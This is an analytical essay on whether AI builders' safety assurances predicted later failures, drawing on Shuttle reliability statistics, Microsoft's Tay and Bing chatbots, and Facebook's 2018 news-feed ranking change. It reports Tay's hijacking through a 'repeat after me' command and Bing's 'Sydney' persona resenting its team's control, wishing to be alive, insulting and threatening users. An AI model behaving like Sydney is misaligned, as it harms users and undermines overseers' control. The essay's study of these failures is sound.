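# How well builders' confidence in their AI systems predicted later misbehavior

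## What counts as vouching for a system, and how such a claim can be checked

When a company releases an AI system, it usually makes a public statement about how the system will behave. It may call the system safe, describe the tests its staff ran, or say that the system behaves better than the previous version. Customers, regulators and journalists often have little other evidence, because most of the testing happens inside the company. Some of these statements have held up and others have failed badly, so it is useful to know how well a company's confidence predicts its system's later behavior.

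A builder is the company or team that develops and releases an AI system. An assurance is a builder's public statement that its system is safe, tested or well behaved. Every assurance has a scope, meaning the uses, users and conditions it covers, but builders often leave the scope unstated. When a carmaker calls a car safe, people generally understand that this means safe for ordinary driving. But people use chatbots for thousands of purposes, and there is much less agreement about which of them the builder had in mind.

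Eight cases from 2016 to 2026 follow. Most of the methods for judging them are older than modern AI. The Space Shuttle, which NASA flew from 1981 to 2011, shows unusually well how those methods work.

### Four kinds of assurance

An absolute assurance, such as "it is safe," is the easiest kind to disprove, because one failure within its scope is enough. *Knowing Machines* (1996), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, describes VIPER, a microchip that British defence researchers designed in the 1980s in response to fears of hidden bugs. Tests cannot cover everything a complex chip might do, so the designers set out to prove mathematically that the detailed design matched a formal specification. *New Scientist* called the result "the mathematically perfect chip." This was a bigger claim than the designers' own, because a chip can perfectly match a specification that is itself wrong. The claim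 of proof could be challenged without a chip malfunctioning, and computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, sharply criticized it. A businessman who had invested much of his small firm's capital in the technology set out to sue for damages, but the firm went out of business before the case was heard.

A comparative assurance ("our safest yet") can be true however often the system fails, as long as earlier versions failed more often. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the Shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second. It would have been true to call the later engines the most reliable yet, but an engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission,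 so they still had about one serious failure for every 80 mission-length firings.

The same engines are an example of a conditional assurance ("safe with these safeguards"). Inspectors kept finding cracks in the turbine blades of the fuel pumps. According to Feynman, NASA reasoned that a crack takes longer to grow into a fracture than a mission lasts, so the engine was safe to fly as long as someone inspected every blade beforehand and replaced the cracked ones. Strictly speaking, a blade that broke in flight would refute this claim only if it had passed inspection, although that distinction matters little to the people harmed when the builder is also responsible for the safeguard. Feynman allowed that the reasoning might be correct, but he doubted that anyone knew cracks always grow so slowly, since the evidence was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades.

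Finally, an assurance can be numerical. Failures refute a stated probability when their frequency is too far from it for luck to explain. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. If that figure had been right, the chance of any loss in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, but Challenger was lost on the 25th. A single loss does not strictly refute such a figure, because rare events do happen. A numerical assurance can also turn out to be too cautious, if failures are rarer than the builder said, while a claim that a system is simply "safe" cannot.

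### Four questions to ask of each case

The same four questions apply to every case. What did the builder claim, and for what scope? What evidence supported the claim? What happened within that scope? Which internal signals existed, and who had them? An internal signal is evidence of a problem that someone inside the company had before the public failure.

Asking about a claim's scope helps separate a false claim from a true one that covered less than its audience assumed. The two need different remedies but are easy to confuse, partly because the definition of failure can shift. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. For the same engines, some at NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and Feynman wrote that "with this definition no engine has yet failed."

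It matters who held a signal because the person giving the assurance may never have seen it. Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers were exaggerating to keep government money coming or sincerely believed their own figure. If they were sincere, he thought, they were almost incredibly out of touch with their engineers. An outsider with only the public statement cannot tell which is true either.

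### What a clean record can prove

The most common evidence for an assurance is that nothing has gone wrong so far. How much that is worth depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which so long a clean run would be a 1-in-20 piece of luck:

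(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If n independent trials show no failure, then the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

If a builder runs 1,000 test conversations with a chatbot and sees no bad answer, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. If the public then has a million conversations a day with it, that result is consistent with as many as 3,000 bad ones a day. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the builder would need about three million test conversations without a bad answer.

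Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions of use match those of the test. A thousand rewordings of the same 20 questions are closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, and members of the public will try things that no tester thought of. But a record usually contains more than a count of disasters. Feynman pointed out that a machine with a tiny failure rate would produce only perfect flights, while a riskier one would also produce troubles and near failures. People can learn a good deal from those problems before the first disaster.

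The rule of three checks evidence before the event. After the event, people can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probability or frequency of something matches how often it happened. A forecaster who gives each of 100 different failures a 10% chance is well calibrated if about ten of them occur. One event is almost never enough to judge calibration, and nobody can score a builder who said only "safe", because that builder gave no frequency to compare with the outcome.

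### The Shuttle estimates

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Over the Shuttle's 135 flights, the managers' figure implies 0.00135 expected losses and the engineers' figure implies 1.35. NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one for every 67 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers' figure.

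The engineers' estimates may have been gloomier than they would have been a year earlier, because Feynman collected them for an inquiry into the Challenger accident. The 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test. The managers' figure implies 0.0011 losses in those flights and the engineers' figure implies 1.1. There was one loss. NASA had redesigned the boosters in the meantime, so the shuttle was not quite the same machine, and a single loss cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from 1 in 300. Still, the result supports Feynman's conclusion that the risk was "of the order of a percent" and that nobody could be much more exact.

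Evidence for a figure of that size was already available. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from early mistakes in new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for a mature solid-fuel rocket. Special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but the Shuttle had two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that these flights had no crews, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

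They also relied on the flight record of 24 launches without a loss before Challenger. By the rule of three, 24 clean flights show only that the risk is below about 1 in 8 per flight. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 such flights.

### Who doubts a technology

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, suggests that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people who are committed to it but did not make it, because they receive the results without the makers' doubts. Uncertainty is high among the makers, who know where the guesses and compromises are, and among people who distrust the whole institution or back a rival technology. The trough is the dip between these two groups on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the technology. MacKenzie considers it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most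 and those who know nothing about it fear it. The trough pattern goes back to his *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance.

NASA's managers fit the description well. The engineers fit it less neatly. For the main engines alone, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
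| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA center whose engine staff he interviewed | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The managers were the most confident, as the trough predicts. But the manufacturer's engineers were some 30 times more confident than the customer's.

Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and similarly found that modelers were sometimes worse than some users at seeing the shortcomings of their own models. She also had difficulty deciding who counted as a maker and who as a user, since scientists at many sites contribute to a large climate model. Both objections to the certainty trough also apply to AI companies, where one team trains a model, another tests it and a third builds the product around it. The trough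 is a good reason to find out who in a company is vouching for a system, but I would not assume that the makers always know best.

### How a known fault becomes normal

Challenger was destroyed after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings meant to seal those joints. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan asks why NASA kept flying, and why much the same thing happened again with Columbia, which was fatally damaged by a piece of insulating foam after years of nonfatal foam strikes.

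Her answer is what she calls the normalization of deviance. A part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers study it, apply a fix or decide how much damage is tolerable, and the Shuttle comes back safely. The accepted damage then becomes the standard for judging the next flight. After enough repetitions, people inside the organization regard as routine something that would alarm an outsider. Feynman describes a flight on which erosion had gone a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. Because a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman argued that there was no safety factor because the rings were not supposed to erode at all, just as a new bridge has none if a beam cracks a third of the way through, even if the bridge is still standing.

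Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's organization kept the people in charge of oversight from learning how serious the erosion was. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, and she does not think that anyone hid it, but the overseers depended on the project groups for their information and analysis. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel was independent but came only infrequently.

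In a rival account, managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. According to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger, she found that nobody broke any rules or knowingly gambled with lives. The engineers' objections complicate her account, since they show that flying in the cold had not become normal to everyone. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not prevail because they lacked the data to persuade the managers that it was unsafe to fly. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why only the people who wanted to stop the launch had to prove their case.

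A more general criticism is that Vaughan's theory is much more useful after an accident than before one. By Vaughan's own account, many parts of the Shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Engineers reviewed these anomalies and accepted many of them, and nearly all proved harmless. In a program that never lost a vehicle, the same steps would look like ordinary learning from experience. NASA also halted flights when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. The theory explains how a dangerous fault can come to seem acceptable, but it provides no way to identify which of the accepted faults is dangerous.

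### Judging after the fact

This difficulty comes partly from hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how predictable it was. Vaughan describes how the warnings looked to the engineers at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the last fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Still others came so often that they looked like normal operation. To judge an internal signal fairly, a reviewer has to start from what its holder could see at the time, including all the similar warnings that led to nothing.

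Selection on the outcome, or choosing cases because they failed, is a separate problem that makes confidence look like a worse predictor than it was. Suppose 100 builders call their systems safe and 95 of them are right. A researcher who studies only the five failures will find that all five builders were confident, and may conclude that confidence is worthless or even a bad sign. To learn whether confidence predicts anything, the researcher would have to compare the failure rates of systems whose builders vouched for them and systems whose builders did not.

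Public records of AI failures cannot supply that comparison. The largest, the AI Incident Database, is meant to collect problems experienced in the real world and is modeled on transportation accident records. Hoffmann (2025) reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it has collected more than 1,200 incidents since it opened in November 2020. It does not include systems that worked as promised, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Hoffmann warns that even the mix of failures is unreliable, because the database depends on journalism and so overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents. It also misses harms that build up gradually and never amount to a single event.

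Eight hand-picked cases cannot give a success rate either, although the builder's confidence largely held in some of them. Internal signals are even harder to compare, because they usually become public when an accident leads to an investigation, a lawsuit or a leak, as happened with the O-ring reviews. Staff at a company whose system never failed may have written just as many worried memos, but nobody outside has had a reason to ask for them.

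## Microsoft's chatbots: Tay in 2016 and Bing in 2023

Some warnings about Bing's chat feature, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, were public from the start because people in an early trial had posted them on the company's support forum. An earlier Microsoft chatbot, Tay, had also failed. The company released it on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company gave a modest assurance at the time, saying that Tay used "relevant public data" that had been "modeled, cleaned and filtered" (CNN, 2016).

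Microsoft gave a fuller description two days after the launch, when Peter Lee, its head of research, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions to make conversations with it a positive experience. He gave no figures for any of the tests. Microsoft had launched another chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and some 40 million people were using it. Lee explained that its success had made the company wonder whether something similar would work in a very different culture.

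Little is known about Tay's inner workings. It replied to people who tweeted at it, and Microsoft expected it to improve through those exchanges. It also had an undocumented function that let users make it tweet any text they wrote after "repeat after me." Members of /pol/, an anonymous message board known for provoking mainstream targets, had been goading Tay since the morning of the launch without much success. Shortly before five in the afternoon, a Twitter user stumbled on the command, which gave hostile users a reliable way to control what Tay posted.

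Tay soon tweeted racial slurs and called feminism a "cancer," according to the news site Semafor. Fortune (2016) reported that one tweet used the word "whore" for Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already suffered a long campaign of online abuse. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Microsoft's mild first response, a statement that called Tay a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft took Tay offline less than 24 hours after the launch.

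Lee blamed a coordinated attack. He wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack." *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) noted that Lee did not say what the oversight was. The repeat function is the obvious candidate. But Tay also learned from its users, and CNN pointed out that Microsoft's filtering did not seem to apply to what Tay learned after launch. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the offensive tweets repeated users' words and how many Tay composed.

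On either explanation, Microsoft may well have cleaned the data it used to build Tay, as it said. But that claim did not cover the text that strangers supplied later, which led to Tay's misbehavior.

Lee's phrase "this specific attack" also makes the failure sound harder to prevent than it was. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted in Fortune, suggested that Microsoft could have blocked a list of words, narrowed the range of replies or had people check Tay's tweets for the first few days. None of those precautions required foreseeing the particular attack. A list of blocked words would have caught most slurs, whether Tay composed or copied them.

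### What XiaoIce could show about Tay

The experience of forty million users could not establish a low failure rate here, because the new conditions did not match the old ones. If they had matched, and each user counted as an independent trial without a disaster, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 13 million.

A Santa Clara University comparison of XiaoIce and Tay cites a New York Times report that young Chinese people often turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or a lost job, and often told it that they loved it. Someone messaging a chatbot for comfort has no reason to provoke it and no audience to impress. Tay's replies appeared in public under Microsoft's name, so users could show off the shocking ones. China's censorship also made political abuse riskier to post. Even by Lee's account, Tay was meant to find out whether XiaoIce's success would carry over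 to a different culture. If Microsoft did not know whether it would, that success was poor evidence that Tay was ready.

The stress tests had a related weakness. People who join a user study mostly try to have a conversation, so the study samples friendly messages. A hostile user searches for the message that produces the worst response. If one friendly message in a million would set off a disaster, a test with 10,000 such messages has only about a 1% chance of including one, and a builder who sees a clean result can reasonably expect few problems from ordinary users. But once one hostile user finds a message that works and posts it on a message board, thousands of people can send it on purpose, and it will work nearly every time. The builder can learn little about that risk from friendly test conversations, however many there are.

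### What Microsoft said about Bing

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later described Tay as a catalyzing event for the company. On February 2, 2023, five days before the Bing launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's work since then in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023). Microsoft had founded a committee on responsible AI in 2017, adopted a set of principles in 2018, opened a dedicated office in 2019 and strengthened its internal standard in 2022. In the summer of 2022, a team had worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to see how its latest technology behaved without extra safeguards. The team identified some well-known risks, such as stereotyped content and convincing falsehoods, and Microsoft's staff then developed ways to measure and reduce the potential harms.

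In its launch announcement of February 7, Microsoft (2023) said it had combined OpenAI's model with its own techniques to give better results "with improved safety." It also described safeguards against harmful content and planned to open the preview to millions of people within weeks. Microsoft gave no baseline or number for "improved safety," so almost nothing that happened later could have refuted the claim. The company did not promise that nothing would go wrong, and Smith had written that "humility will serve us better than self-confidence."

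Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the testing in more detail, although this version dates from April, after the trouble. Before the preview, experts ran numerous rounds of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Other testers looked for faults without acting as attackers. Microsoft also describes an automated method, in which experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content and a program used them to chat with Bing as a user would. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing, then labeled the conversations. It followed guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. This method can cover far more conversations than human testers could, but only for kinds of harm that somebody has thought to write a template for.

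### Sydney

A week after the launch, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to the new chatbot. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) reports that the conversation began normally. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self," the part of the mind that people hide, and asked for the most unfiltered answers possible. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of the Bing team's control and wanted to be alive. One reply mentioned engineering a deadly virus, and a safety filter deleted it moments later. After about an hour, the chatbot said its name was Sydney and declared its love for Roose. For much of the next hour, it kept returning to the subject and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then started talking about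 love again.

Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot and that most people would never use it that way. Others got combative replies with less pushing. Arab News' *Is Bing too belligerent?* (2023), which carries an Associated Press report, describes a long conversation about Bing's past mistakes in which the chatbot compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder. The news agency also got defensive replies after only a handful of questions about those mistakes. In screenshots that Silicon Republic described, someone asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing and ended up arguing with the chatbot about whether the year was 2022. Such screenshots are difficult to verify, but several users and news sites reported similar replies.

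In mid-February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. This explanation fits how Bing worked. Bing sent the model the recent conversation along with each new message, so once a conversation had turned hostile or romantic, the model had text in that tone to continue.

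Microsoft added that most people would not run into this because it took "a lot of prompting," and that 71% of the feedback on Bing's answers was a thumbs up. The Associated Press had needed much less prompting. The 71% figure does not measure how bad the worst answers were.

Microsoft then limited the length of chats. B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot* quotes the company's notice of a cap of 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* also reports a limit of five turns per conversation. Microsoft soon raised that limit to six and said it intended to go higher. Five turns is a surprisingly low limit for a problem that supposedly starts at 15 questions. Microsoft may have wanted a wide margin, or it may have seen the problem begin earlier.

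The limit also made the product more like what Microsoft had tested. Scott told Roose that the vast majority of conversations in testing had been shorter and more focused than Roose's. Microsoft's evidence therefore came mostly from short chats, but the product it released allowed long ones, and the launch announcement did not limit its assurance to short chats.

### The warnings before the launch

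Microsoft confirmed to reporters that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot "Sidney" was misbehaving. It had become rude after Gupta compared it unfavorably with Sophia, a humanoid robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another reply, quoted in *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023), included the line "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

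The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quotes similar replies from a second user, who reported having access from the second week of December to the first week of January. One user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

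The existence of these posts is well documented. Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, at first suspected a hoax but traced the thread to Microsoft's website. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy remains. It is slightly less certain that the chatbot's replies are authentic, because Mollman could not independently confirm them. But Gupta posted them a week before ChatGPT came out and almost three months before Roose's conversation, and it is hard to see how anyone could have invented text so similar to what Bing later produced.

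It is unclear whether anyone in charge had read the earlier complaint about Sydney. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type." He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Unlike the launch announcement, his claim that no one had complained was simply false, though he may well have believed it. The complaint had gone to a representative who did not recognize the product, and it may never have reached anyone who could have delayed the launch.

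Managers did act on other signals. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Microsoft had obtained OpenAI's technology more than a year earlier and had quickly found it too inaccurate for search. He said it was still not good enough in November 2022. So Microsoft was watching for wrong answers and delayed the product because of them. Ribas did not mention hostility toward users, and it was not among the risks that Smith named.

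The evidence that OpenAI urged caution is weaker. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about rushing its technology into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes the warning in the same general terms. Neowin wrote that OpenAI had warned of the kind of conversations that later occurred. Engadget's version is closer to the Journal's wording, and a warning not to rush is much less specific than Gupta's complaint.

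According to the Indian news site Madhyamam, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before the model's release and without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft has described the board's reviews, which confirms that the board existed. The company first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that they had. The claim that OpenAI had advised against the test still comes only from press reports.

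The confirmation matters because Microsoft had said in 2023 that the Indian trial was based on "earlier models," which made the complaints seem to be about an older, different system. It is still unclear whether GPT-4 wrote the replies that Gupta posted.

### Could Microsoft have found the fault in the lab?

Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, put it more mildly in a company statement, saying that her team had known new challenges would emerge and had therefore released Bing gradually, starting with a small group. By May, Microsoft (2023) was calling the preview "critical to our success." Lee had made a similar argument after Tay, writing that nobody could fully predict how people would misuse such systems without learning from mistakes. OpenAI later made a similar case for gradual release.

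The argument is sound for rare faults. Suppose testers hold 50 long conversations with a chatbot. If 1 such conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, they have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it happen, while a large public would run into it every day. But if 1 in 10 goes badly wrong, they have about a 99.5% chance of seeing it at least once. Microsoft gave no rate for Bing in its February explanation. Still, journalists ran into the problem within about a week of the launch, and the Associated Press did so with an obvious test, asking the chatbot about its own mistakes. That suggests the fault was common enough for a small team to find in a few afternoons of long conversations.

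ChatGPT, which used similar technology, was far less likely to insult people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed OpenAI's guardrails. But if press reports of OpenAI's warning are right, Microsoft may instead have used a model that had not yet had enough training and so had fewer guardrails to remove. Either way, methods for making a chatbot less hostile already existed.

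The Indian trial is the biggest problem for Scott's defense. It put the chatbot in front of ordinary users, and one of them found the fault and reported it in detail, which is how Scott said public use should work, but Microsoft missed the report. Early release finds faults only if somebody reads what users send back. A big company's forum receives a great many complaints, though, and this one stands out partly because of what happened later. Semafor's reporter thought that executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but that they should have known from Tay and other cases how easily chatbots misbehave when users provoke them.

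### What changed after Tay

Microsoft released Bing differently from Tay. It had put Tay straight onto an open platform, whereas Bing's first users had to join a waitlist and sign in with a Microsoft account. Red teams attacked Bing before its release, and filters checked its replies. What a user typed affected only that user's conversation, so hostile users could not spoil the chatbot for everyone else. Microsoft had to withdraw Tay altogether, but it could keep Bing running with shorter chats.

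Several of these changes guard against malicious users. Microsoft had drawn that lesson from Tay in 2016, when it said the chatbot would stay offline until engineers could "better anticipate malicious intent." But some of Bing's strangest replies went to people who were not attacking it, such as the person who wanted to see a film. Microsoft had also used testers who were not playing attackers. Either these testers did not encounter the hostility or their findings did not stop the launch.

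Microsoft also kept relying on apparently trouble-free records in other countries. In 2016 it had been encouraged by XiaoIce's popularity in China, and in 2023 Parakhin pointed to Sydney's year of use in several markets. Sydney was the better precedent because it was a direct forerunner of the new Bing, but a search of Microsoft's own forum would have shown that its record was not trouble-free.

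## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, introduced a change to the news feed as a way to make Facebook better for people's well-being. Staff at the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, studied complaints about the change in detail and took at least one proposed fix to him. Microsoft's managers, by contrast, may never have read the early complaints about their chatbot Sydney.

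The news feed is the list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. A recommender system, which is software that predicts what each person will respond to, ranks these posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system first gathers posts from a person's friends, groups and followed pages. A simple model picks out about 500 of them. Other models then estimate how the person will respond to each one, for example by commenting or by scrolling past. The system turns these estimates into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Staff decide which responses matter and how much each should count, and Facebook changed both in January 2018.

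### What Zuckerberg promised

On January 11, 2018, Zuckerberg announced that people would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) that the cut did not apply to advertising. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would favor posts that led to "conversations and meaningful interactions," such as a friend's request for advice or a news article "prompting lots of discussion." He did not distinguish friendly from hostile discussion.

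Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time "more valuable." At the end of the month he told investors to expect better "longterm measures of wellbeing," according to TheWrap's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Says More Changes Are Coming to News Feed*. He gave no figure or date for the improvement, so nobody could score the forecast precisely.

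He based it on research into active and passive use. *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), by two Facebook researchers, had summarized that research a month earlier. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, some students spent 10 minutes only reading Facebook, while others posted or talked to friends there. By that evening, the readers reported a worse mood than the others. In a study with Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially when they talked with close friends. But people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, even though liking a post is a form of interaction.

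The research was weaker than Zuckerberg implied. The media researcher Patti Valkenburg and colleagues later reviewed studies of active and passive use and found that most did not support the expected links with well-being. They suggested that researchers also look at what people say and to whom. The studies Facebook cited were mostly about contact between friends. Even if such contact is good for people, arguing with strangers under a news article may not be.

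Facebook also had a business reason for the change, which it publicized much less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Zuckerberg may still have been sincere about well-being. An employee argued in a training video that protecting users' well-being also served the business, since people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

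### How the points worked

Facebook kept the formula secret, but in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes a staff note of December 21, 2017, about a new measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. The team had little more than a month to choose its weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would then write.

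Part of the evidence was about what kept people posting rather than what made them feel better. The weights also did not always follow the survey answers. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with enough added text earned 30 points, as much as a long comment. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts and comments.

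The table applies the weights from early 2018 to two invented posts, each shown to 1,000 people. One is a family photo, and the other is an attack on a local politician that starts an argument.

| Response | Points each | Family photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 | 2 | 10 |
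| "Significant" comment | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| **Total points** | | **460** | **1,170** |

The photo gets more than twice as many responses, but the attack gets about two and a half times as many points, mostly from its 30 comments. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens," which are roughly words, so a five-word insult could qualify. Since the feed uses predictions, the totals must be divided by 1,000 to get the expected points from the next viewer. The attack ranks higher because its expected score is 1.17 points, compared with 0.46 for the photo.

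Facebook tried to favor friends by multiplying the points by 0.5 for people who only shared a group and by 0.3 for strangers. If friends' responses to the photo count in full and only strangers argue about the politician, the attack drops to 351 points and ranks below the photo. If the people arguing share a group, the attack scores 585 and still ranks above it. The real system weighed thousands of other signals, but the example shows how a formula designed to encourage conversation could promote arguments.

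The "angry" emoji later attracted most of the attention. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that press coverage made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new emojis had the same weight. The objection is fair, and the emoji hardly matters in this example, since the attack would still score 970 without any points for angry reactions. But Facebook had also been misleading about the weights. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), it told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes," when they counted five times as much.

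### Why tests before launch could miss the problem

Facebook told Metz that it had run three tests of the formula on a subset of users before launch. Companies usually do this with an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old, then comparing their responses. Such a test is much better evidence than Microsoft's user studies for Tay, because it measures how people respond during normal use.

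An A/B test can show how people respond to posts that already exist, but it provides little evidence about the posts that the new formula will encourage. Publishers and political parties have little reason to change what they write while only a few of their readers have the new feed. They adapt after everyone has it, when they notice which posts now do well.

The early results also looked good by the measures Facebook watched most closely. Staff wrote in November 2019 that MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. But Hagey and Horwitz reported that time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The two accounts may cover different periods or measure time differently. High engagement is poor evidence of well-being, because people comment on things that upset them. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when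 users' approval was a misleading measure of a chatbot update.

### What staff found

Some of the doubts predated the MSI formula. When Facebook began to give reaction emojis extra weight, a staff member warned that favoring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Outsiders also had some warning from a 2017 report, recalled by Nieman Lab (2021), that highly political publishers were especially good at making their readers angry.

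In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. This was the most direct evidence against Zuckerberg's prediction that people's time would be more valuable, although the reporting doesn't give the share who thought so. But users did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

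That fall, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying," which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." He was not a neutral witness, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

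In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. An upsetting but important story could attract both clicks and angry comments, so the correlation does not prove that outrage caused the clicks. The researcher was more worried about incentives, and expected some publishers to make money at the expense of their audience's well-being.

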